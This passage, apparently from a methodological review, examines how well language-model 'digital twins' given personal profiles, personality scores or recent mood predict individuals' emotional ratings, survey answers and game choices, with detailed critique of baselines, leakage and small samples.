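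If Ben now rates post 2 as 1 instead of 3, it is still the post that stirs Ana most, but it becomes one of the two that stir Ben least. Its average falls to 3.5, so the first predictor gives it the same rating as posts 1 and 4 for both readers. The second predicts 5 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben on every post, and its average error is still 0.5. Neither prediction reflects that post 2 stirs Ana more than her other posts do and Ben less than his average. Even the combination predicts 5.25 for Ana and 1.75 for Ben on post 2, too low for her and too high for him, although its average error across all posts is only 0.375.

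A profile may help a model predict how strongly a person reacts in general, but not which things affect that person most. Someone's neuroticism score could help a model predict that they rate most bad news as very upsetting, but not that stories about missing children affect them far more than stories about war. To show that a profile captures such reactions, a model has to predict ratings more accurately than a baseline that combines the person's usual rating with the item's typical effect.

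Researchers can also test a predictor only on the items where a rater disagreed with the majority, since a predictor that follows the majority gets all of these wrong. In He et al.'s study, these made up 20 to 23 percent of items. Their models got 37 percent of them right on harmlessness and 36 percent on helpfulness. The researchers take this as evidence that the models captured something individual, but random choice among the three labels would get 33 percent right. Across all items, the models did not significantly beat a predictor that always gave each rater's own most common label.

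A model that predicts an experiment's average effect can seem to predict individuals when it doesn't. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined digital twins' answers in 12 experiments, each with two conditions. In a framing experiment, which tests how wording affects choices, the twins predicted the average effect fairly well: the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. Wang and colleagues then subtracted each condition's average from the people's and the twins' answers and correlated what remained. The correlation was 0.003, so the twins predicted almost nothing about how individuals differed from the average. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people in each condition would have left the average effect unchanged. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

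Accuracy scores that give partial credit can be well above zero even when the predictions don't distinguish between people. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 members of a German household survey. They scored each numerical answer as 1 minus the error divided by the range of the scale, so a prediction of 6 for a true 5 on a 1-to-7 scale earns 0.83. With an empty profile, one model scored about 0.65 even though its answers did not vary between people. With the full profile, its accuracy was 0.76, and the correlation between its predictions and the real answers across people rose from zero to 0.50. They also divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, where a ratio well below 1 means that the twins are too alike.

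### How consistent people are with themselves

People do not always give the same answer twice, so no predictor can be expected to match every answer. Test-retest consistency measures how closely people's answers match their own answers to the same questions some time later. Researchers often divide by it:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ test-retest consistency

For Twin-2K-500, a survey of about 2,000 Americans designed for building digital twins, Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an accuracy of 0.72 and a normalised accuracy of 0.88. People's own consistency was therefore about 0.82.

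A normalised score can be high even when the profile adds little, because dividing by consistency raises the baselines too. (Even random answers scored 0.63 before normalisation in one digital-twin study.) Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe twins that used two-hour interviews and reached a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for twins with only demographic information. The interviews closed about a third of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency (0.09 of 0.26), which is more informative than the 0.83 score.

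Test-retest consistency isn't a strict ceiling on prediction accuracy. Suppose someone picks "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, independently on each occasion. Their answers on two occasions match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a predictor that always predicts "yes" is right 80 percent of the time, so its normalised accuracy (accuracy divided by retest consistency) is 1.18. Retest consistency is a poor guide to the maximum accuracy because it compares two noisy answers, whereas accuracy here compares one noisy answer with a noise-free prediction.

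Changes in mood between the two tests also make people look less consistent. A model that knows the reader's mood on the day could predict some of the resulting changes in their answers, so the retest would set the ceiling too low. A retest within an hour may set it too high, because people may remember their earlier answers.

### Common errors

Leakage happens when the profile contains the answer the model has to predict. It was obvious and deliberate when Di Cursi and colleagues gave models people's true trait scores as a stress test. It is harder to notice when a written summary draws on all of a person's answers, including the target, or when the profile has a near-copy of the target question. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicate questions and reserved 183 others for testing.

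Baselines can also leak the answer if they include the ratings they predict, as the averages in the Ana and Ben example do. If we instead predict each rating from the average of that reader's other three, the error rises from 0.5 to 0.67. In a study that follows people over time, both the profile and the baselines should use only data from before the rating being predicted.

Researchers can test a model on the same people it was fitted to if they only claim to predict those people's future answers. The result is weak evidence about new people, because the model may have learned each person's usual level. The competition system that Hryhoryeva and colleagues describe did well on arousal largely because of people who already had entries in the training data. To support a claim about new users, researchers have to test the model on people whose data was all kept out of training.

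Many ratings do not make up for too few people. In the study by He and colleagues, the 2,100 judgments per task came from only 21 raters, and DeMasi and colleagues had 15 people in one dataset and 31 in the other. With 20 readers, an observed correlation of 0.30 across people is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to 0.66, whereas with 500 readers the range is about 0.22 to 0.38.

Small samples are especially risky when researchers try many set-ups and highlight the best. He and colleagues tried 64 combinations of model, type of example and number of examples. Compared with using no examples, the average gain was 2.8 points on harmlessness, while their recommended combination gained 9.9. They chose that combination using the same items on which they report its accuracy, so some of its advantage is probably luck. Testing it on new items would show how much.

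Some studies use simulated users, as when GPT-4o played the PRISM participants in the P-DPO experiment. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a test for one weakness of such simulations. A model plays someone who either likes or dislikes risk, then chooses between sales regions that differ in risk and between phone cases that differ in colour. The change in persona should affect the choice of region but not the choice of colour. If it affects both, the simulated person's preferences are more tightly connected than the description justifies, and a short profile will seem to predict more about people than it does. Simulated users can help researchers find faults in a method cheaply, but only real people's answers can show that a profile predicts real people. The swapped-profile control can also help test for sycophancy by showing whether an assistant is responding to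 its actual user.

### A checklist for any claimed gain

- Does the model do better with the right profile than with no profile, demographics alone or a similar person's profile?
- Does it beat the person's own average and last recorded state, using only earlier data?
- Does it beat the person's usual level combined with the item's typical effect?
- Does the study report correlations across people and within each person, as well as average error?
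- Could the profile contain the target answer or a close copy of it?
- How many people were in the test, and were they new to the model if the claim is about new users?
- Did the researchers choose their best set-up before seeing the test results?
- Did real people supply the answers, and how consistently do they repeat them?

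## Whether a profile and prior mood improve prediction of emotional responses

In most experiments a profile has improved predictions of people's emotional responses, but usually by a small amount and not for every model. Researchers know less about prior mood, because they have rarely tested it separately from the rest of the profile.

### How much a profile explains in iNews

Hu and Collier recruited 291 people in Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and set quotas to balance age, gender, politics and region. Each participant spent about 45 minutes rating around 50 Facebook posts from British news outlets, and each of the 2,899 posts received about five sets of ratings. The posts came from three periods between April and July 2024, before, during and after the general election campaign. For each post, participants saw a screenshot with the headline,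 picture and number of reactions, then rated their valence, arousal and dominance (how in control they felt) from 1 to 7.

Participants also completed a survey that produced 47 profile variables, most of them about demographics, politics, news habits and trust in particular outlets. The short psychological part consisted of the BFI-10, a three-question reasoning test, four statements about emotional reactivity (such as "My negative feelings feel very intense") and ten PANAS items.

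Hu and Collier then used regression to work out how much of the variation in arousal ratings different kinds of information could explain.

| Information in the regression | Variance in arousal explained |
|---|---|
| The post | 13.1% |
| The profile | 15.2% |
| The post and the profile | 28.6% |
| The post and the participant's identity | 31.7% |
| The post, the profile and the participant's identity | 37.7% |

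"Identity" here means a separate adjustment for each participant, which covers their general tendency to rate high or low, whatever its cause. The profile did nearly as well as identity, so it seems to account for most of that tendency. This is probably an overestimate, though accounting for that much with 47 survey answers would be impressive.

Hu and Collier measured how well the regression explained the same ratings they had fitted it to. With 291 people, even 47 random numbers per person would appear to explain about 16 percent of the differences in their ratings (47/290). A question with several possible answers, such as employment status, can need several coefficients, which would raise that percentage further.

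The last row of the table also suggests overfitting. Each participant filled in the profile only once, so identity already accounts for anything the profile could reveal about their general tendency. Adding the profile to identity should explain almost nothing more, but it raised the total by 6 points. Hu and Collier attribute part of this increase to the regression's cautious estimates of identity effects. If overfitting accounts for the whole increase, the profile's true share is closer to 9 percent than 15.

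No single variable explained much. Income explained the most, about 1 percent of the variance left over by the other variables, followed by agreeableness at 0.9 percent. Neuroticism and the PANAS score were among several at 0.8 percent. Participants had also rated three standard passages that psychologists use to calibrate emotion ratings. When Hu and Collier added these ratings to the regression with the post and the profile, the variance explained rose from 28.6 to 32.8 percent, suggesting that a few past responses can add information that a long survey misses.

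### What language models did with the iNews profiles

Hu and Collier tested language models on 30 randomly chosen participants. They set aside 32 of each person's ratings as possible few-shot examples and used the remaining 579 ratings for testing. They put the profile in the prompt as a list of survey questions with the participant's answers. This table shows the percentage of arousal ratings that each model predicted exactly when given a written description of the post.

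| Model | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.4 | 36.4 |
| Grok-2 | 29.5 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 33.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.4 | 27.5 |

Six of the seven models improved, and GPT-4o got worse. For Gemini, the way the post was shown mattered about as much as the profile. Replacing the description of the post with the screenshot participants had seen raised Gemini's accuracy from 29.4 to 37.0 percent, and adding the profile raised it to 39.6 percent.

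Some of the improvement may come from the role the prompt assigned rather than from individual differences. The prompt with the profile also told the model that it was a person from the United Kingdom whose first language was English, while the prompt without the profile assigned no role. That instruction might make a model answer more like a typical British reader, regardless of whose survey answers followed. Hu and Collier did not run the swapped-profile control, which could have settled this.

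They also gave Gemini some of the participant's own earlier ratings. These are its exact-accuracy percentages with written descriptions:

| Earlier ratings in the prompt | Without the profile | With the profile | Gain from the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 35.1 | 36.1 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 39.7 | 42.3 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 42.1 | 44.4 | 2.3 |

Gemini did better with 32 earlier ratings and no profile than with the profile alone. Adding the profile to those 32 ratings gave a further gain of 2.3 points, and Hu and Collier conclude that profiles and past ratings provide complementary information. But that gain is only about 13 of the 579 ratings, and with 8 earlier ratings the profile slightly increased the average error. The benefit of combining them could be real, but 30 people are too few to establish it.

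Adding a few examples can also make predictions worse. Gemini's accuracy with the profile fell from 36.4 to 32.1 percent when it was also given four earlier ratings, and it needed 16 to clearly beat the profile alone. Four ratings of unrelated stories are a poor guide to someone's habits, and Hu and Collier suspect that the model gave them too much weight. They did not report how well a participant's own average would have predicted the test ratings, so it is unclear whether Gemini learned anything from the 32 examples beyond how high that person's ratings usually are.

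### Newer models on the same ratings

Those seven models are now old. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on the same 579 ratings, again using written descriptions of the posts. The table gives their average errors in points on the 1-to-7 scale.

| Model | Arousal, no profile | Arousal, profile | Valence, no profile | Valence, profile |
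|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 0.99 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-4.1 Flash | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.97 | 2.29 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

The profile reduced the error on valence for every model. On arousal it helped only GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek, and the results for dominance were also mixed. If the models were using the profiles to tell readers apart, the profile should have helped more on arousal, because readers disagree much more about arousal than about valence. Perhaps the models' default valence ratings were wrong for nearly everyone, and role-playing an ordinary person made those ratings more realistic. Swapping the profiles between readers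 would also test this explanation.

The task is still hard after two years of general progress. With a written description and the profile, the best older model got 38.0 percent of arousal ratings exactly right, and the best newer model got 36.4 percent. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and the profile lowered its exact accuracy by 4 points in Hu and Collier's test but raised it by 1 point in the test by Shi and colleagues. These numbers are fragile, and differences in the set-up can evidently matter as much as the profile does.

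Training a model for the task worked better. Shi and colleagues had five large models compare cases in pairs, such as one post with two different readers, and vote on which reader would react more strongly. They turned the votes into a ranking with Elo, the chess rating system, and trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B called SubJudge to reproduce it. From a description of the post and the reader's profile, SubJudge predicted arousal with an average error of 0.75 and an exact accuracy of 42.3 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar results (0.78 and 44.4 percent) when given the profile and 32 of the reader's own ratings.

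However, SubJudge's success is not clear evidence that profiles help, because the iNews comparison includes it only with profiles. The improvement could come from learning how readers in general use the scale. On valence, SubJudge's error was 0.94, slightly worse than the untrained GPT-5.4's error with the profile.

### Personality scores without the rest of the survey

The iNews profile mixes personality with income, politics and much else. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Big Five scores alone in *Persona-E²*. Thirty-six university-educated people aged 18 to 25 each read 3,111 short texts from news, social media and personal stories, and chose which of six emotions they felt, or "neutral", for each text. Models then predicted these choices for a subset of texts on which people with similar personalities tended to agree, which should favour a model that has personality scores.

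GPT-5.1's first guess was right 29 percent of the time without the scores and 27 percent with them. When asked to reason step by step about the scores, it was right 31 percent of the time. The correct emotion was among its top two guesses 49 percent of the time without the scores and 56 percent with them. With the scores, first guesses became more accurate for two of four small open models and slightly less accurate for the other two. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 100 predictions, in which case GPT-5.1's drop from 29 to 27 percent is a difference of only two answers.

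The scores improved the models' predictions only slightly, but they had a much larger effect on how convincing the models' explanations were. Five reviewers compared three explanations for each prediction: one written without personality information, one with Big Five scores, and one with Myers–Briggs types, a popular scheme that sorts people into 16 categories. For GPT-5.1, they judged the Big Five explanation the most plausible 70 percent of the time.

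Yang and colleagues also grouped the 36 readers by personality and found that people agreed more with members of their own group than with others. They take this as evidence that personality shapes emotional responses. They may well be right, but the group with the largest difference had only three members, who could have reacted alike for other reasons.

### Why iNews cannot isolate prior mood

None of these experiments separates prior affect from the rest of the profile. In iNews, the PANAS score was one of 47 variables, and the language models received either all of them or none. The only separate estimate is the 0.8 percent from the regression, which has the same overfitting problem as the rest.

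The way Hu and Collier scored PANAS also makes it a poor test. They combined the ten items into a single net score, positive affect minus negative affect. With the earlier idealised formulas for valence v and arousal a, the subtraction gives

(v + a)/√2 − (a − v)/√2 = √2 · v

Arousal cancels out of the net mood score, so a reader who is happy and calm would get the same score as one who is equally happy and wide awake. Hu and Collier's main analysis predicted arousal, so the score omitted the part of prior mood that seems most relevant. Each participant also had only one mood score for around 50 posts, many of them upsetting, and their mood may have changed as they read.

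A better experiment would measure each reader's mood on several days and test the same model with and without the mood score. It would also test the model with the reader's score from a different day. If those predictions were as good as the ones made with the same-day score, the score would be useful only as a sign of the reader's usual mood. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran such a test. The closest evidence comes from people who reported their mood repeatedly.

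### Estimating how someone feels now

Hryhoryeva and colleagues won the SemEval-2026 Task 2 competition. Its data came from American service workers, who answered "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of feeling words and marked their own valence (five levels) and arousal (three levels) on a grid. The training set has 2,764 entries from 137 people. One part of the competition was to estimate how people felt from what they had just written, and another was to forecast how their ratings would change by the next entry.

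For estimating current feelings, using a person's own examples instead of other people's barely improved the valence correlation but reduced the average error from 0.685 to 0.590. One explanation is that strangers' examples are enough to teach a model which words go with better or worse moods, while the person's own examples show how high or low that person tends to rate. For arousal, the error was almost the same with either kind of example.

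Noor and colleagues ran the ablation that iNews lacks, removing one kind of information at a time. They measured prior mood using the person's last rating and the average of up to three recent ones. They represented identity as a list of numbers that the model learned for each person in the training data. The scores below combine correlations between people and within each person.

| Information in the model | Valence | Arousal |
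|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.632 | 0.382 |
| Text and prior mood | 0.638 | 0.404 |
| Text and identity | 0.649 | 0.460 |
| Text, identity and prior mood | 0.659 | 0.442 |

Adding prior mood raised the score by 0.006 to 0.022 in three of the four comparisons and lowered it in the fourth. These differences are too small to trust, because the same two designs with identity appear to be in Noor and colleagues' main experiment, and their scores there differ from these by about 0.01.

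Prior mood was more useful for people who were not in the training data, because the model had no learned identity for them. It raised the combined score from 0.642 to 0.666 for valence and from 0.541 to 0.586 for arousal. The arousal gain came entirely from telling people apart, because the correlation between people rose from 0.560 to 0.660 while the correlation within each person fell slightly. Recent ratings apparently helped the model predict who was generally more activated, but not when a given person was more activated than usual.

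A simple average of the last three ratings shows the same pattern more clearly. For valence, its between-person correlation was 0.835, higher than any text model's. Its within-person correlation was −0.088, so it did not track changes in a person's valence over time.

### Forecasting how a mood will change

Text was the best indicator of current mood, but it helped little in forecasting later mood. One participant wrote about feeling content and calm, and reported the highest possible valence. About seven hours later the same person felt dizzy and unwell and reported the lowest, a change that a reader could not have predicted from the first entry.

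Forecasts from the last rating alone had correlations of 0.615 for valence and 0.670 for arousal with the actual changes, far higher than those from Noor and colleagues' model, which included the text. The competition's organisers found a similar gap with simpler methods. When they added the text to a regression on the last rating, the correlations fell to 0.430 and 0.405. With only about 2,600 changes to learn from, a model will find chance patterns in the hundreds of numbers that represent each entry, even though it could in principle ignore the text.

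It would be easy to conclude from the high scores that prior mood is a powerful guide to future mood. Most of the success is regression to the mean: unusually high ratings tend to fall and unusually low ones to rise. Suppose that ratings are equally spread out at each entry, and that the correlation between one rating and the next is ρ. The correlation between the last rating and the coming change is then negative, and its size is

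√((1 − ρ)/2)

In the SemEval data, ρ was 0.337 for valence and 0.239 for arousal. The formula gives 0.58 and 0.62, close to the predictor's 0.615 and 0.670. The test had only 46 people, so sampling error could easily account for the differences.

The formula also implies that the last rating predicts change better when moods persist less. If moods were very stable, with ρ at 0.8, the correlation with change would be only 0.32, compared with 0.71 if successive ratings were unrelated. A model can therefore score high on this task while predicting poorly how someone will feel next. The correlation between the last rating and the next one is ρ, so the last rating explains about 11 percent of the variance in the next valence rating and 6 percent in the next arousal rating.

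Even this small relationship mostly reflects differences in people's usual moods. About 33 percent of the variation in valence was between people. If each person's mood varied at random around their own average, these differences alone would produce a correlation of 0.33 between successive ratings, almost exactly the observed value. Within individuals, Noor and colleagues found average correlations of 0.004 for valence and −0.049 for arousal. Short series bias these correlations downwards, so moods may have persisted a little, but there is no sign that they persisted much.

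The winning forecasts fit this account. Hryhoryeva and colleagues used recent ratings, the previous change and a few learned numbers for each person, and found that leaving out the text worked best. Their correlations were 0.675 for valence and 0.683 for arousal. If people's moods fluctuated at random around a personal average, a forecaster who knew that average exactly would reach a correlation of 0.71. The system may have done well simply by estimating each person's average mood.

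The improvements also look smaller in points on the scale. Always predicting no change in valence gave an average error of 1.26. Using the last rating reduced this to 1.17, and Noor and colleagues' best system reduced it to 1.05. That system's predicted changes in valence varied much less than the real ones, with a standard deviation of 0.99 compared with 1.71. Predicting small changes reduces the average error, but it makes a system bad at anticipating the sharp drops in mood that someone offering support would most want to know about.

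Despite these results, prior mood could still help predict immediate reactions. The median gap between entries was about six and a half hours, and a bad mood that fades by the evening could still affect how someone responds to a post a minute later. For now, the evidence is better for including a person's usual mood in a profile than for including their mood on the day.

### Judging emotional support with a user's profile

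A model can also use a profile to predict how someone will rate a conversation. In *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), 50 people discussed a real personal problem with up to five chatbots and rated each conversation on ten qualities, including empathy, safety and whether it improved their mood. This produced 183 usable conversations.

Four language models then rated the same conversations in three conditions. They saw only the dialogue in the first and also had the user's profile in the second. The third added a running account of the user's inner state, for which a separate model guessed after each reply what the user was thinking, feeling and hoping for. The table shows the correlation between each model's ratings and the users' own, averaged over the ten qualities.

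| Judge | Dialogue only | With profile | With profile and simulated inner state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The profile helped all four judges, by 0.03 to 0.08 on average. It helped most on questions that depend most on the user's own experience. When the judges rated whether the conversation had improved the user's mood, DeepSeek-R1's correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.46 and Qwen's from 0.43 to 0.54. On safety, which an outsider can assess from the dialogue, three of the four judges did slightly worse with the profile.

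Personality may have contributed little to this result, because the profiles in EmoHarbor also describe the user's problem, emotional state and goals. A judge who knows that a user wanted practical advice can easily tell, without any trait scores, that sympathy alone would disappoint them. Ye and colleagues also did not test emotional state separately, so here too the effect of prior mood can't be separated from that of the rest of the profile.

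A model inferred the simulated inner state from the profile and the conversation, so it contained no new facts about the user. It still helped three of the four judges at least as much as the profile did, presumably by making them consider each reply from the user's side. The result is therefore evidence for a better way of using a profile, not for measuring people's moods.

Ye and colleagues then used simulated users and a simulated judge to score 20 chatbots, and concluded that the chatbots were good at general empathy but poor at adapting to individuals. GPT-4o, for example, scored 4.60 out of 5 for safety but 2.79 for giving responses that suited the user. The judge's correlations averaged below 0.5, which is too weak to support fine distinctions between chatbots. The ranking also has a conflict of interest, because Qwen3-235B was both the judge and the chatbot with the highest overall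 score.

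## Whether a profile improves prediction of answers and choices

One person can answer hundreds of survey questions in a few hours, so researchers can build a long profile and still hold back many answers for testing. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,058 Americans in early 2025 for *Twin-2K-500*. Participants answered 500 questions over three sessions and repeated some in a fourth, which took about 2.4 hours in all.

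| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 |
| Personality (19 questionnaires) | 279 |
| Cognitive ability | 85 |
| Economic preferences, such as patience and attitude to risk | 34 |
| Experiments on cognitive biases | 48 |
| Whether to buy a product at a stated price | 40 |

Digital twins received the answers to the first four types of question and predicted the answers to the other 88 questions. GPT-4.1 mini scored 71.7 percent, with partial credit for near misses, while random guessing scored 59.2 percent. When participants answered the same questions again at least two weeks later, they scored 81.7 percent against their own earlier answers. Relative to that score, the twins' normalised accuracy was 87.7 percent.

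Some of the errors came from the model's own knowledge and leanings. When the survey asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct number, 54. Another question described a vaccine that killed 5 percent of recipients but prevented a flu that killed 10 percent of those who caught it. About 45 percent of people said they would refuse it, compared with 4 percent of their twins.

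### How much the profile contributed

Toubia and colleagues compared the twins with random guessing but not with a model that had no profile, so the 87.7 percent could mostly reflect what GPT-4.1 mini had learned in training about people in general. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team that included several of the same researchers, later made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share an article or apply for a job. The paper compared GPT-4.1's predictions of each person's answers at four levels of information, counting random guessing as the lowest.

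| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty profile | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins with full profiles beat random guessing by 11.9 points, about the same lead as in the original test. But the model beat it by 10.5 points even with an empty profile. Demographics added 1.2 points, and the other 486 answers added 0.2, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.37). The correlation for the empty profile is above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model could respond to those differences.

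Peng and colleagues also tried newer models (GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro). GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off still gave the best results overall, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

To find out whether the problem lay in the models or the profiles, the researchers trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Unlike the twins, it learned from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 of those answers and the full profiles, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so much of the problem seems to be that the profiles contain little information about these outcomes.

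### Why the ranking improved but the errors did not

The full profile raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 but left accuracy almost unchanged. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographics predicts 3 for both and is off by one point each time. A model with full profiles might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point each time.

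There is also a more general reason. Let r be the correlation between predictions and answers across people, and let s be the spread of the predictions as a fraction of the spread of the answers (both measured as standard deviations). If the predictions are right on average, the mean squared error, as a fraction of the variance in people's answers, is

1 + s² − 2rs

Predicting the average for everyone gives s = 0 and an error of 1. With r at 0.197, the lowest possible error is 0.96, which the model reaches when s is also 0.197. If the predictions vary half as much as the answers (s = 0.5), the error is 1.05, worse than predicting the average for everyone. A profile can therefore improve the ranking without reducing the error, because it also makes the predictions more varied. Peng and colleagues' accuracy measure uses absolute rather than squared errors, but the same trade-off applies.

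The full-profile twins' predictions were under-dispersed, meaning they varied less than people's real answers, for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion, which it is if the twins stand in for a population, because a simulated survey would contain too few people with strong views. For predicting individuals, though, the formula shows that weak information should produce cautious predictions. They also found that the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with an empty profile than to those of the real people (average differences of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1). This is also weaker evidence of a fault than it seems, because a real person's answers contain noise that no model can predict.

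### What a two-hour interview adds

Richer profiles helped much more in a study that asked about people's lives and opinions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on society, and followed up on their answers. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and took it again two weeks later. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict answers to 150 of the survey's questions and gives no partial credit.

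| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 0.44 |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| A paragraph people wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
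| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The lower figures that Kinzinger and Hartmann cite (0.74 for demographics and 0.83 for interviews) come from an earlier version of the study, which reached 0.86 with interviews and survey answers together. In both versions, demographics did much worse than interviews. In the latest version, demographics barely beat guessing the most common answer, while interviews and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between demographics and people's consistency with their own answers.

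This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues' results, but the two studies tested different kinds of prediction. Someone's work history, religion and views on abortion reveal a good deal about their other answers to a social survey, but much less about how they will react to an unfamiliar article or advertisement. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with one another or with the interview, but the remaining questions still covered related subjects.

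An interview can contain more than a set of scores because people mention facts that no scale measures, such as a divorce, an arrest or a job they had to give up. Park and colleagues identified two ways the model used such facts. For about one question in ten, it could retrieve an answer the person had given while talking about something else, and for about four in ten it could infer an answer from the interview. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

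How people spoke had little effect on accuracy. When a model reduced the interviews to bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the speaker's style, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent. Deleting a random 80 percent of each transcript lowered it to 67.1 percent, so a fifth of an interview provided about three-quarters of the gain over demographics. The self-written paragraphs were short, contained much the same information as demographics, and did no better, which suggests that a narrative does not help just because it is a narrative.

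Interviews were better for predicting answers about background, work, religion and well-being, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes. This explains why using both worked better than using either alone. Park and colleagues did not test trait scores by themselves, so they can't say how much more information an interview contains than a Big Five profile.

They tested whether the twins could predict people's Big Five scores. With demographics alone, the average error was 0.65 points on a 1-to-5 scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. Interviews reduced it to 0.57 and survey answers to 0.49, while people's own answers differed by 0.30 between the two occasions. The corresponding correlations look far better, at 0.73 for demographics and 0.83 for interviews. But Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues compute correlations within each person,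 across questions. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a model can get a high correlation without distinguishing between people.

Richer profiles also made the twins less generic. In a check on 200 participants, twins with only demographics matched a model with no profile on 75 percent of answers and the real person on 61 percent. Twins with interviews and survey answers matched the model on 64 percent and the person on 73 percent. The gap in accuracy between political groups narrowed from 7.9 to 5.2 points. When those groups answered the survey twice, their consistency also differed by 5.2 points.

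### Choices in games

Richer profiles did not help Park and colleagues predict what people did with money. Participants played five economic games with real stakes, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. The researchers scaled all choices from 0 to 1. The average prediction error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with interviews, and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers together. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

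The twins tended to choose what would earn the most money, and richer profiles did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how far they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a record of what someone did in similar situations should be more useful than a description of what they are like.

*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open models could predict each decision a student made in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, using the student's earlier decisions, conversations with the opponent, or both. Forty-two students at a Chinese university had each played six rounds against each of five AI opponents. Both players got 2 points if they both cooperated and nothing if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 3 points and the other got nothing. Students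 could talk to the opponent before each round, so they could promise to cooperate and then defect.

The main measure was the probability that a model rates cooperation as more likely in a random round where the student cooperated than in a random round where the student defected. Guessing scores 0.50. The models scored 0.80 with past decisions, 0.70 with conversations and 0.79 with both, so adding conversations to past decisions did not detectably improve prediction. Adding the current round's conversation to the game's earlier decisions did change which predictions were wrong. Accuracy rose from 76 to 95 percent when students kept their word and fell from 65 to 17 percent when they broke it.

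In Zhang and colleagues' study, each opponent was GPT-4o instructed to be extremely high on one Big Five trait, and students cooperated more with opponents whose trait they shared. For each standard deviation by which a student scored higher on that trait, cooperation rose by 4.1 percentage points, but the models' predictions rose by only 0.8. To correct this error, the researchers also added the students' real Big Five scores, from a 44-item questionnaire, to a prompt that already held all past decisions and conversations. This reduced the 3.3-point shortfall to 2.5 points.

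The scores reduced this one bias by about a quarter, but Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the predictions improved overall. The bias itself is also uncertain, because the evidence for it is an exploratory analysis of 42 students. Telling the models how the student compared with others on the opponent's trait, without naming the trait, worked no better than giving them all five scores. The models apparently had trouble predicting how sharing the opponent's trait would affect a student's behaviour, even when the prompt stated how high the student scored on it.

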